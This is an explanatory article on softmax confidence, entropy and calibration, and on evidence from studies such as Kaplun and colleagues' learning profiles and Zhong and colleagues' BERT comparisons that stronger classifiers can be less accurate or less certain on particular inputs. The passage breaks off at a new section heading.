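# Why better classifiers can become less certain about some inputs, and what this means for calibration

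## What do confidence, softmax entropy and calibration measure?

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh et al., 2022) describes a photograph of corn cobs to which weak classifiers assign the label "honeycomb" with high probability. Somewhat stronger classifiers no longer favor "honeycomb" but do not yet assign a high probability to "corn", so they are less certain about this photograph than the weaker ones.

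The corn picture is an exception, since classifiers usually become more certain as they become more accurate. People who use classifiers often rely on that certainty, for instance to decide which pictures a person should check. Whether the exception is a problem or just a curiosity depends on what "certain" means, because people use the word loosely for several different quantities.

### From raw scores to probabilities

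The last layer of a neural network produces one raw score per label, which the literature calls a logit. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores z₁ to z_K of K labels into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. Only the differences between scores matter, so the scores (2, 0) and (102, 100) both give 0.88 and 0.12. No label gets a probability of exactly zero, though it may get one small enough to round to zero.

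Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, the one that belongs to the label the model ranks first. Softmax entropy takes in the whole list:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. For the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. For (0.5, 0.5), it is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. The maximum for K labels is log₂ K, so a classifier that spread its probability evenly over the thousand labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, would have an entropy of almost 10 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms instead and report entropy in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). This scales every figure by the same factor, so comparisons between them are unaffected.

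With two labels, confidence determines entropy, and one falls whenever the other rises. With three or more labels, predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats confidence and entropy as separate measures and adds another, the margin between the two highest probabilities.

| Probabilities | Confidence | Margin | Softmax entropy |
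|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.47 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.97 bits |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.37 bits |

The last two rows have the same confidence, but the bottom row has higher entropy, which indicates less certainty, and a larger margin, which indicates more. Confidence and entropy can even rise together. For example, a model that moves from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.65, 0.175, 0.175) gains five percentage points of confidence while its entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.28 bits. So falling confidence on an input does not imply rising entropy, or vice versa.

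*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects the distinction between confidence and uncertainty to how each is used. Confidence concerns one specific answer and helps decide whether to accept it. Uncertainty, as the paper uses the term, is the spread over all possible answers and helps decide whether to abstain or look for more information. The paper adds that both are easy to obtain from a classifier, because its labels form a fixed list, but much harder to define for a language model that writes free text, where many different strings can express the same answer.

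### Log loss

Confidence and entropy depend only on the model's output. Log loss also depends on the true label, because it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label.

Suppose there are only two labels for the corn picture, and a weak model gives 0.9 to honeycomb and 0.1 to corn, while a stronger one gives 0.5 to each (the numbers are invented). Softmax entropy roughly doubles, from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Log loss, which depends on the true label, improves from 3.32 bits to 1 bit. If the picture had shown a honeycomb, the same change would have raised log loss from 0.15 bits to 1 bit.

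Log loss is also what training usually minimises, averaged over many labelled examples. A model gets the lowest loss on a single example by putting all its probability on the label that turned out to be true. But expected log loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, a standard result cited in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). If 30% of the people who look at a blurred digit call it a 7 and the rest call it a 1, then probabilities of 0.3 for 7 and 0.7 for 1 give the lowest expected loss, and a more certain prediction gives a higher one.

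### Calibration and how to measure it

A model's probabilities can be too high or too low as a matter of habit, and calibration is the absence of such a habit. Guo and colleagues give the usual example: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols, with ŷ for the predicted label, y for the true one and p̂ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

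A finite test set can't show exactly how well a model is calibrated, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two inputs share a value. The usual approach is to group inputs into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence, meaning the model is right more often than its confidence implies. The diagram doesn't show how many inputs fall in each bin, so a large gap may involve very few inputs.

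Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of inputs, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures, which fall into two bins. In the first bin, its confidence on 60 pictures averages 0.95 and it gets 54 right, so it is overconfident by 0.05. In the second, its confidence on 40 pictures averages 0.60 and it gets 28 right, so it is underconfident by 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07. Over all 100 pictures, average confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.82, a difference of only 0.01, because the errors in the two bins nearly cancel. The absolute value in the formula prevents this cancellation.

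ECE can be too low because errors can cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns. If half the inputs in a bin have confidence 0.62 and accuracy 0.68, and the other half have confidence 0.68 and accuracy 0.62, the bin's gap is zero. Sampling noise pushes ECE up, because each bin's accuracy is measured on a limited number of inputs and will differ slightly from its expected value. The usual estimate is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, as *V-ECE* (2026) notes. Both effects are reasons to be somewhat suspicious of a small difference in ECE between two models. ECE is still the most common measure of calibration, according to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025).

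ECE in this form also measures calibration only for the top label. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) sets this beside a stricter definition, which requires every predicted probability to match its label's frequency. A model can satisfy the top-label definition and still have the wrong entropy. If a model outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) for every picture in a group, but the three labels occur 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, its confidence is exactly right and the group adds nothing to ECE. Yet the entropy of its output is 0.97 bits, while that of the true frequencies is 1.37 bits. A low ECE is therefore only indirect evidence that a model's entropy is accurate.

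### Temperature scaling

The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were mostly overconfident, and the larger ones were more so. The correction they preferred was temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. For the scores (2, 0) and T = 1, confidence is 0.88. At T = 2, the scores become (1, 0), confidence falls to 0.73, and entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits. A temperature below 1 raises confidence and lowers entropy. At T = 0.5, confidence is 0.98. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same.

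One chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled inputs the network did not train on. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls temperature scaling arguably the most common calibration method and observes that the fitted temperature is typically above 1, as one would expect if networks are usually overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that scaling reduced a 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

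Temperature scaling uses the same fitted number, the temperature, for every input. A temperature above 1 raises the entropy on every picture whose scores are not all equal, whether or not the model was overconfident about that picture. Because rescaling alone can raise entropy, comparing an old model with a new one on a single input requires knowing the temperature each model used.

### Ambiguous inputs and gaps in learning

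A probability of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but can look up the answer only for the word. Researchers call uncertainty "aleatoric" when it lies in the input, as when several labels are defensible for one picture, and "epistemic" when it comes from what the model has not learned.

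Softmax entropy is 1 bit for both the coin and the word. It combines the two sources of uncertainty, and no calculation on a single list of probabilities can separate them.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits, including some drawn to fit several labels. Softmax entropy was high on these ambiguous digits, as it should be. On pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen, it was more or less arbitrary, and networks trained on the same data could give the same picture low entropy, high entropy or anything between. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) objected to the stronger claim that softmax outputs reveal nothing about gaps in learning. They used datasets with little ambiguity, where gaps in learning are the main remaining source of uncertainty. Their objection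 seems fair for such datasets, but it doesn't help with a photograph that could be either ambiguous or merely hard.

Researchers usually try to separate ambiguity in the input from lack of learning by training an ensemble of several networks and averaging their probabilities. The entropy of the average splits exactly into the members' average entropy and a remainder that measures their disagreement. If two networks both output (0.5, 0.5), the average has 1 bit of entropy, all of it from the members' own entropy. If one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average also has 1 bit, all of it from disagreement. Many researchers interpret the members' average entropy as ambiguity in the input and the disagreement as lack of learning.

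Splitting an ensemble's entropy into average entropy and disagreement is mathematically sound, but interpreting the two parts as ambiguity and ignorance has held up poorly in tests. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites a benchmark in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they carried nearly the same information. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) reports the same coupling in five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels. Disagreement rose with average entropy, and it was not systematically higher on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than on ordinary test pictures. Part of the problem is that when all five networks have failed to learn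 the same thing, they agree, and their shared ignorance is counted in the average entropy, which is supposed to measure ambiguity.

Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on how the inputs are described. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes of points overlap when only one feature is known but separate cleanly when a second is added. The corn may be a similar case, since it could pass for a honeycomb at low resolution but plainly not at full resolution.

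### Many inputs and one input

Calibration is of limited help for judging a single prediction, because it compares probabilities with frequencies, and a single input has no frequency. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) defines a model as calibrated if the probability it gives to a label equals the average probability of that label within the group to which it assigns the input. These groups can be very coarse. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give the extreme case of a language model that ignores the preceding text and always predicts each word at its overall frequency. This model is fully calibrated but close to useless. They also show that for any fully calibrated model, average entropy over all inputs equals the uncertainty in the inputs plus the information in them that the model fails to use. This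 constrains only the average, so the entropy on any particular input can still rise or fall.

In an example from *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), a calibrated predictor may output 50% heads because the coin is fair or because the predictor cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. If one coin lands heads 90% of the time, the other 10%, and both turn up equally often, then 50% is correct on average across the two coins but off by 40 percentage points for each.

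Calibration is a property of many inputs taken together, whereas confidence can rise or fall on a single input as models improve, so neither calibration nor such a change can be inferred from the other. It is natural to want calibration on every input separately, since a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case. But for forecasts of a continuous quantity, Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) proved in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* that no finite dataset can verify this if the forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same input.

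## What shows that a better image classifier can be less certain about an image?

Most of the evidence comes from one paper by Kaplun and colleagues, released in 2022 and published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023. They compare a classifier's accuracy over a whole test set to a student's final grade, which doesn't show which questions the student got right or how that changed over the year. So they compare the outputs of a long series of networks, from poor to good, on a single image.

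### Learning profiles

They call the resulting curve a learning profile. The horizontal axis shows global accuracy, which is the average accuracy on the whole test set. The vertical axis shows some measure of the predictions that networks with that accuracy make for the one image.

Drawing such a curve takes a training recipe and a resource n that can grow, such as the number of training steps. Training is partly random, so the same recipe with the same n gives a slightly different network each time. For each global accuracy p, one finds the n at which the networks average p, and then looks at what those networks do with the picture:

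- The accuracy profile is the share of them that label the picture correctly.
- The softmax profile is the average of their probabilities, label by label.
- The entropy profile is the average of their softmax entropies.

The entropy profile averages the entropies of the individual networks' outputs. The entropy of the softmax profile can be higher, because averaging the probabilities first, as an ensemble does, adds in any disagreement between networks. If half the networks output (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9), the softmax profile is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit, while the entropy profile is only 0.47 bits.

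Kaplun and colleagues used global accuracy for the horizontal axis, not the number of training steps, because they wanted to put different resources on the same axis, and a training step has no equivalent in parameters or training pictures. Using global accuracy also helps when comparing two architectures. If both are right on 60% of the test set, a difference between them on one picture can't be due to one of them being more accurate overall.

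The choice has some drawbacks. Global accuracy must never fall as n grows, or one value of p would correspond to several values of n. Stopping training early can ensure this. The curve also has no values at accuracies that the networks never reach. And it distorts time, because accuracy can jump within a few epochs (passes through the training data). In the ImageNet experiments, this happens when there is a drop in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment. The team saved extra checkpoints (copies of the network) around those drops to fill in the curve.

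The profiles behave as expected on an ordinary picture, such as a photograph of a dog from ImageNet-v2, a later test set built to resemble ImageNet's. As ImageNet accuracy rises, accuracy on this photograph rises too, and softmax entropy falls.

### Measuring how far a profile goes the wrong way

The non-monotonicity score adds up all the drops in a profile P:

nmono(P) = ∫₀¹ max{0, −dP/dp} dp

Where the curve rises, the maximum is zero and the stretch adds nothing. Where it falls, the stretch adds the size of the fall. For entropy the wrong direction is up, so the team puts a minus sign in front of the entropy profile before computing the score. Here is an invented picture, with straight lines between the points:

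| Global accuracy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the picture | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Softmax entropy (bits) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Between 0.4 and 0.5, accuracy on the picture falls with a slope of −1.5, which adds 0.15 to the accuracy score. The last stretch adds 0.05, for a total of 0.20. Entropy rises only once, from 0.6 to 1.1 bits, so the entropy score is 0.5 bits.

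In this example, the best networks are more accurate on the picture and more certain about it than the weakest ones. Both scores are still above zero because accuracy and certainty each fell at some point between the weakest networks and the best. So a high score does not mean that the best networks are less certain than the weakest.

A curve that falls, recovers and falls again can have a score larger than the curve's range, which would be 1 for accuracy, because many small drops can add up. The paper also states that the score can't exceed this range, but that is guaranteed only for a single drop.

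### The experiments

The team trained three standard image networks on ImageNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169, using 10 random seeds for each. Every run lasted 90 epochs, and the team tested each network at about 30 evenly spaced checkpoints, plus 10 around the drops in learning rate. They used ImageNet's validation images and four test sets that differ from ImageNet, including ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons.

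The researchers trained ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, with and without pretraining on ImageNet. They computed the profiles from 50 runs, each using its own random subset of the training images, and then smoothed the curves.

Pictures fall into four types by accuracy profile. A picture with an accuracy score above 0.1 is non-monotone, and the rest are sorted by which of three template curves is closest. Even poor networks get an easy picture right, so its template is a flat line at 1. One easy picture is a shed painted as a school bus, even though it comes from outside ImageNet's usual range. Even the best networks get a hard picture wrong, so its template is a flat line at 0. Accuracy on a compatible picture tracks global accuracy, so its template is the diagonal.

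The shares in the table come from the pie charts in Kaplun and colleagues, and all the networks in it were trained from scratch.

| Network and test set | Non-monotone | Easy | Hard | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.9% | 8.6% | 18.9% | 47.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 29.4% | 11.4% | 18.7% | 40.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-v2 | 24.9% | 5.3% | 30.4% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 25.1% | 2.1% | 54.1% | 18.7% |
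| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30.6% | 18.6% | 9.1% | 41.6% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 31.9% | 17.7% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

In every row, at least a quarter of the pictures are non-monotone. I would not rely on the exact figures, but that is a lot for something that doesn't show up in averages at all.

The 0.1 cut-off could have been set higher or lower, and with 10 seeds, accuracy on a single ImageNet picture can only change in steps of 0.1 before any smoothing. Some of the pictures have wrong or debatable labels, and a better network should lose accuracy on those.

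### Corn, honeycomb and the "DNN Dunning-Kruger effect"

The table counts pictures on which accuracy falls. When discussing these pictures, Kaplun and colleagues mention that softmax entropy is also non-monotone on some pictures, so that more accurate networks are less certain than less accurate ones. They call this the "DNN Dunning-Kruger effect" (DNN stands for deep neural network), after the finding from psychology that people with little skill at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it.

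Their example is the photograph of corn cobs that weaker networks, in this case ResNet-50s early in training, classify as a honeycomb. They say only that there "seems to be" an intermediate range of accuracy where networks are uncertain between "honeycomb" and "corn".

The psychological label fits this picture well because the weak networks are both certain and wrong. It fits the general definition less well, because entropy can also rise on a picture that weak networks classify correctly, for example when better networks detect a second object in it.

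The corn case is also only one image, and the paper reports no entropy for it. A softmax profile averages over runs, so part of the apparent uncertainty in the middle range could come from differences between runs, with some predicting corn and others honeycomb.

### Falling accuracy is not rising entropy

Accuracy depends on the true label but entropy does not, so either can change without the other. Suppose a network moves from 0.6 on the right label and 0.4 on a wrong one to 0.1 and 0.9. It now misclassifies the picture, but its entropy has fallen from 0.97 to 0.47 bits. The corn networks, by contrast, start out wrong, so their accuracy on the picture cannot fall, and their entropy rises as they shift probability away from the wrong label.

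Another of the paper's examples is a picture that contains a Dalmatian and a soccer ball and is officially labeled "Dalmatian". Only the more accurate networks give much probability to the ball. This is reasonable, since the ball is in the picture, but it lowers their accuracy on this picture.

The paper's most quotable numbers all concern accuracy. About 31% of CIFAR-10 test pictures have an accuracy score above 0.1 for ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The paper gives no such count for entropy, only a plot of how the entropy scores are distributed over the CIFAR-10 test set and a few example pictures from ImageNet. The 0.1 cut-off would not carry over to entropy either, because accuracy ranges from 0 to 1 while entropy over ten labels ranges from 0 to 3.32 bits. The paper shows that entropy non-monotonicity exists, but how common it is remains much less clear.

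### Pretraining nearly removes both

In charts for CIFAR-10 by Kaplun and colleagues, pretraining raised the share of compatible images from 41.6% to 87.2% for ResNet-18 and from 40.7% to 84.3% for DenseNet-121. After pretraining, no other type made up more than 7.7% of the images for either network. Entropy scores also fell sharply, and Kaplun and colleagues describe the share of images that still had non-monotone entropy as vanishingly small.

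Pretraining affected the softmax profiles far more than architecture did. The distance between two profiles is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, averaged over test pictures and accuracy levels. It is 0 for identical profiles and at most 1. Between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the distance was 0.092 when both were trained from scratch and 0.12 when both were pretrained. Between a network trained from scratch and a pretrained one, it was 0.42 to 0.5.

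It is tempting to conclude that pretraining cures the problem. But the two groups differed in much more than their starting weights, as the training details in Kaplun and colleagues show:

| | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | 100 epochs on ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, with a new last layer |
| CIFAR-10 pictures per run | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Epochs on CIFAR-10 | 30 | 3 |
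| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights) | 0.0005 | None |
| Tests per epoch | 2 | 10 |

Over a whole run, the networks trained from scratch processed 300,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, counting repeats, in about 2,350 updates of 128 pictures each. The pretrained networks processed 15,000 in about 120 updates of the same size. The pretrained networks had much less opportunity to learn something about a picture and then lose it again, and their learning rate was ten times lower.

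Entropy is also harder to interpret for the fine-tuned networks. A new last layer usually starts with nearly even probabilities, and a short run at a low learning rate may do little more than sharpen them. Entropy would then fall on almost every picture, whatever the network had learned from ImageNet. The networks trained from scratch also start with nearly even probabilities, but they train long enough to become certain and then change their predictions.

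Training both groups with the same schedule, data and learning rate would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such run. The paper's pretrained recipe gives far smoother profiles than its from-scratch recipe. The ImageNet weights are a plausible reason, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the gentler training.

### CIFAR-10-Neg

Kaplun and colleagues built a test set, CIFAR-10-Neg, from individual pictures on which accuracy falls as networks improve. Better networks do worse on the set as a whole.

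They began with the test pictures of CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten labels as CIFAR-10. To remove wrong and ambiguous labels, they kept only the pictures classified correctly by a version of CLIP (a network pretrained on pictures and their captions) that had been trained further on CIFAR-10. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks, computed the accuracy score of every remaining picture, and took the 100 highest-scoring pictures from each class.

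As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 pictures falls by about 20 percentage points. Some fall is guaranteed for ResNet-18, because the team chose the pictures for showing one. The team didn't use DenseNet-121 to choose the pictures, so it is the better test, and its accuracy fell too. If the high scores had come only from chance events in the ResNet-18 runs, a different architecture would not have shown the same decline.

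Pretrained networks show the opposite pattern. The better they do on CIFAR-10, the better they do on CIFAR-10-Neg. CLIP's final result was guaranteed, because the filter kept only pictures that CLIP classifies correctly. The results for the pretrained ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 are more informative, but these networks may have already trained on some of the pictures, since CINIC-10 takes many of its pictures from ImageNet. The caveat about differences in training schedule also applies here.

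CIFAR-10-Neg is good evidence that accuracy can fall on clearly labelled pictures, but it does not show that certainty also falls, because a network that switches to a wrong answer may assign it a high probability.

### Later tests

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found similar groups of pictures in a much larger study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and tested them on data from a different source, such as another hospital. Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on the new data too. The team searched for subsets of the new data where those models do worse.

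For chest X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the full new dataset but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 X-rays (77% of the total). For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, it was 0.89 over the full set and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 pictures. In PACS, a dataset of objects in different artistic styles, only about 6% of the pictures formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation, so the effect depends heavily on the data.

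Searching through enough pictures can turn up a pattern by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the subsets with one group of models and tested them on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The pictures misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so the selected pictures weren't merely the hardest ones.

Their models included pretrained ones, which makes it harder to believe that pretraining always removes the problem. But they pooled these with models trained from scratch, so we can't tell from the overall correlation what happens among pretrained models alone.

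Two studies of forgetting come closer to the original design because they follow individual pictures through training. Stern and Weinshall (2023), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, defined the forget fraction as the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly at some epoch but gets wrong at the end. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, for instance, the network may have learned to classify another 13% of the pictures correctly while forgetting 5%. They found such forgetting in several kinds of network, even when overall accuracy never fell. The networks had classified many of the forgotten pictures correctly for a large part of training, so a brief fluctuation is unlikely to explain those errors.

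They also trained ResNet-18 on between 10% and 90% of CIFAR-100, and the forget fraction was clearly largest with 10%. The 31% figure for CIFAR-10 might well be smaller with the full training set, since those networks each trained on only a fifth of the available pictures.

Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, tried to recover correct answers the network had forgotten during training. They averaged the final network's probabilities with those of earlier checkpoints, chosen for how many of the forgotten images they classify correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 65.3% to 68.3%. Using evenly spaced checkpoints instead gave 67.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing checkpoints this way. On CIFAR-100, evenly spaced checkpoints gave no gain and the chosen ones gave about half a percentage point.

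These later studies all measured accuracy. They make it much more believable that classifiers get worse on particular images as they improve on average, but nobody seems to have repeated the entropy measurement on newer image classifiers.

### Training time is not model size

Kaplun and colleagues varied training time, not network size, in all of the profile experiments, so the "weaker" networks were earlier checkpoints of the same runs. They say they did this to save computation. Ten runs with 30 checkpoints each give 300 networks, whereas training 30 sizes with ten seeds each would take 300 runs.

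They also argue that the substitution does little harm, citing a growing body of work in which training time, dataset size and model size have qualitatively similar effects. That argument is reasonable for averages but weaker for single images, since two resources could raise overall accuracy in the same way and still change the answers for different images.

Later work gives some reason for doubt. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) compared networks with different numbers of units per layer, or widths. They set up the networks to keep learning comparable across widths, and mostly trained them on data without repeats. On CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million CIFAR-10-style pictures, sufficiently wide networks gave nearly the same raw scores on individual test pictures at every stage of training.

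In that setting, training a wide network for longer changes its answers, but making it wider barely does. If entropy on an image rose and then fell during training, it would do so at about the same time in all the wide networks, so comparing the finished networks would not reveal it. The agreement was weaker on ImageNet, where the answers of narrow networks moved away from those of wide ones as training went on, so size could change the answer on a particular image.

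*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports similar evidence. In one experiment, the researchers edited CIFAR-10 pictures so that simple statistics, such as average pixel values, matched those of a different class. Early in training, networks often assigned the edited pictures to that other class, in one case over 40% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. By the end of training they did so much less, often at a rate below chance. Model size had very little effect on how these rates changed during training.

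Stern and colleagues studied forgetting in small, base and large versions of ConvNeXt, a more recent image network, trained on ImageNet. The forget fraction grew with size, although the three versions had similar accuracy. But the forget fraction compares each network with its own earlier checkpoints, so it doesn't show what changes when a user replaces one finished network with a larger one. Testing this directly would require training several sizes to completion, with many seeds for each, and comparing their entropy on each image.

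## How can a real change on one input be told from noise?

Even two training runs of the same model disagree on many inputs, so comparing one small model with one large model will almost always find inputs on which the large one does worse.

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, measured this disagreement for BERT, a language model that is pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on labelled examples of one task. Their main task was MNLI, in which the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Two copies of the same pretrained network, fine-tuned with different seeds, gave different answers on about 8% of inputs, though their overall accuracies differed by about 0.1 percentage points. With different pretraining seeds, the disagreement rose to 10–11%.

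In a comparison of one model of each size, the largest BERT was worse than the next size down on 4.5% of inputs and better on 7%. Noise could account for nearly all of the 4.5%, because two equally accurate runs that disagree on 8% of inputs can each do better than the other on up to 4%.

These flips barely show in overall accuracy because they cancel. Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs, and a coin toss decides whether a run is right on each of 1,000 of them. Two runs will then differ on about 500 inputs, or 5%, but a run's accuracy will typically differ from the average across runs by only 0.16 percentage points.

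Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times and found that results on different test pictures were nearly independent. For example, the network classified one picture correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. It classified both correctly in 21.8%, close to the 22.0% expected if the results were independent. This independence did not hold for short training runs. Networks trained for 4 epochs varied in accuracy by 0.56 points, rather than the 0.22 expected under independence, so some of them really were better than others. Learning profiles include many barely trained networks, so part of the scatter on one picture may come from runs that are ahead or behind overall.

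How often runs with different random seeds disagree depends heavily on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, with five seeds per task. Pairs of runs agreed on 98% of answers about the sentiment of film reviews, but on only 68% in COPA, a small two-option test of cause and effect where guessing would give 50% agreement.

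### Counting the inputs that get worse

Zhong and colleagues trained BERT in five sizes, from 4 layers to 24. For each size, they pretrained 10 networks with different seeds and fine-tuned each one 5 times per task, which gave 50 models per task. A size's accuracy on one input is the share of those 50 models that get it right. If 45 of the 50 smallest models and 20 of the 50 largest are right, accuracy on that input falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

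Averaging over 50 models reduces the noise, but with thousands of inputs, some will still show a large fall in accuracy by chance. To find out how many, the team compared two groups of models that differ only by chance. They put half of the small models and half of the large ones into group A, and the rest into group B. Both groups have the same mix of sizes, so their expected accuracy on any input is the same.

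The next step is to choose a threshold t, such as a fall of 0.4 or more, and count the inputs that reach it in each comparison. If all the runs are independent, then

true share that gets worse ≥ expected value of (share reaching t, small against large − share reaching t, A against B)

The inequality holds for each input separately:

- If the large models really are worse on an input, it adds 1 to the count on the left and at most 1 to the right.
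- If the large models are equally good or better, the input adds nothing to the left, so it must not add anything positive to the right. Suppose the small models are right 80% of the time and the large ones 90%. The real comparison then centres on a gain of 0.1, while the mixed one centres on zero. A chance fall of 0.4 is more likely in the mixed comparison, so the input's expected contribution is negative.

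Five fine-tuned models that share a pretrained network are not independent, and this can break the proof. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which each pretraining run of a small model has a 10% chance of making it always right on some input, and otherwise makes it always wrong. The large model is right in 20% of its fine-tuning runs, so it is better on average. But with two pretraining runs per size, there is a 1% chance that both small networks are always right, and the large model then looks 80 percentage points worse. The mixed groups can never differ by that much, so the baseline doesn't count this false alarm.

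They therefore combined the five fine-tuned versions of each pretrained network into one prediction, which left 10 independent predictions per size. Here is the result on MNLI for the smallest size against the largest:

| Fall in accuracy of at least | Small against large | Mixed groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.22% | 0.35% | 3.87% |
| 0.9 | 0.91% | below 0.0001% | 0.91% |
| 1.0 | 0.48% | below 0.0001% | 0.48% |

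The largest model is worse than the smallest on at least about 4% of inputs (3.87%), even though its overall accuracy is about 10 points higher. Treating all 50 models as independent would have given a lower bound of 6%. Choosing the threshold with the biggest difference inflates the bound, by up to about a tenth according to the team's estimate. Correcting for this could lower the 3.87% to roughly 3.5%.

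Between the largest size and the next one down, the lower bound is only 1.2%, while comparing single models gave 4.5%. The true share may be anywhere above 1.2%, so 4.5% could be about right, but a comparison of two models is no reason to believe it.

Wrong labels are an obvious possible explanation. One of the researchers checked the labels on a sample of inputs that the smallest models almost always got right and the largest almost always got wrong. These were mixed with ordinary inputs as controls, and the researcher didn't know which were which. On MNLI, 66% of the worsening inputs had a correct label, compared with 86% of the controls. Another 17% had a debatable but reasonable label, compared with 5% of the controls. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 50 inputs. Bad labels explain some of the falls, but most of the labels were correct, and the team could see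 no pattern in the correctly labelled cases.

These results all concern accuracy. Zhong and colleagues did not count the inputs on which larger models are less certain, and their proof does not carry over to entropy unchanged because it requires a yes-or-no result from each run. Entropy can take many values, so a model with lower entropy on average can still produce very high values more often.

One can solve this by recording, for each run, whether the entropy on an input is above a cut-off fixed in advance, such as 1 bit. If "at or below 1 bit" replaces "correct", the same proof gives a lower bound on the share of inputs where larger models exceed the cut-off more often than smaller ones. This method doesn't detect a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 bits, because both values are below the cut-off.

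### Averaging runs can create uncertainty

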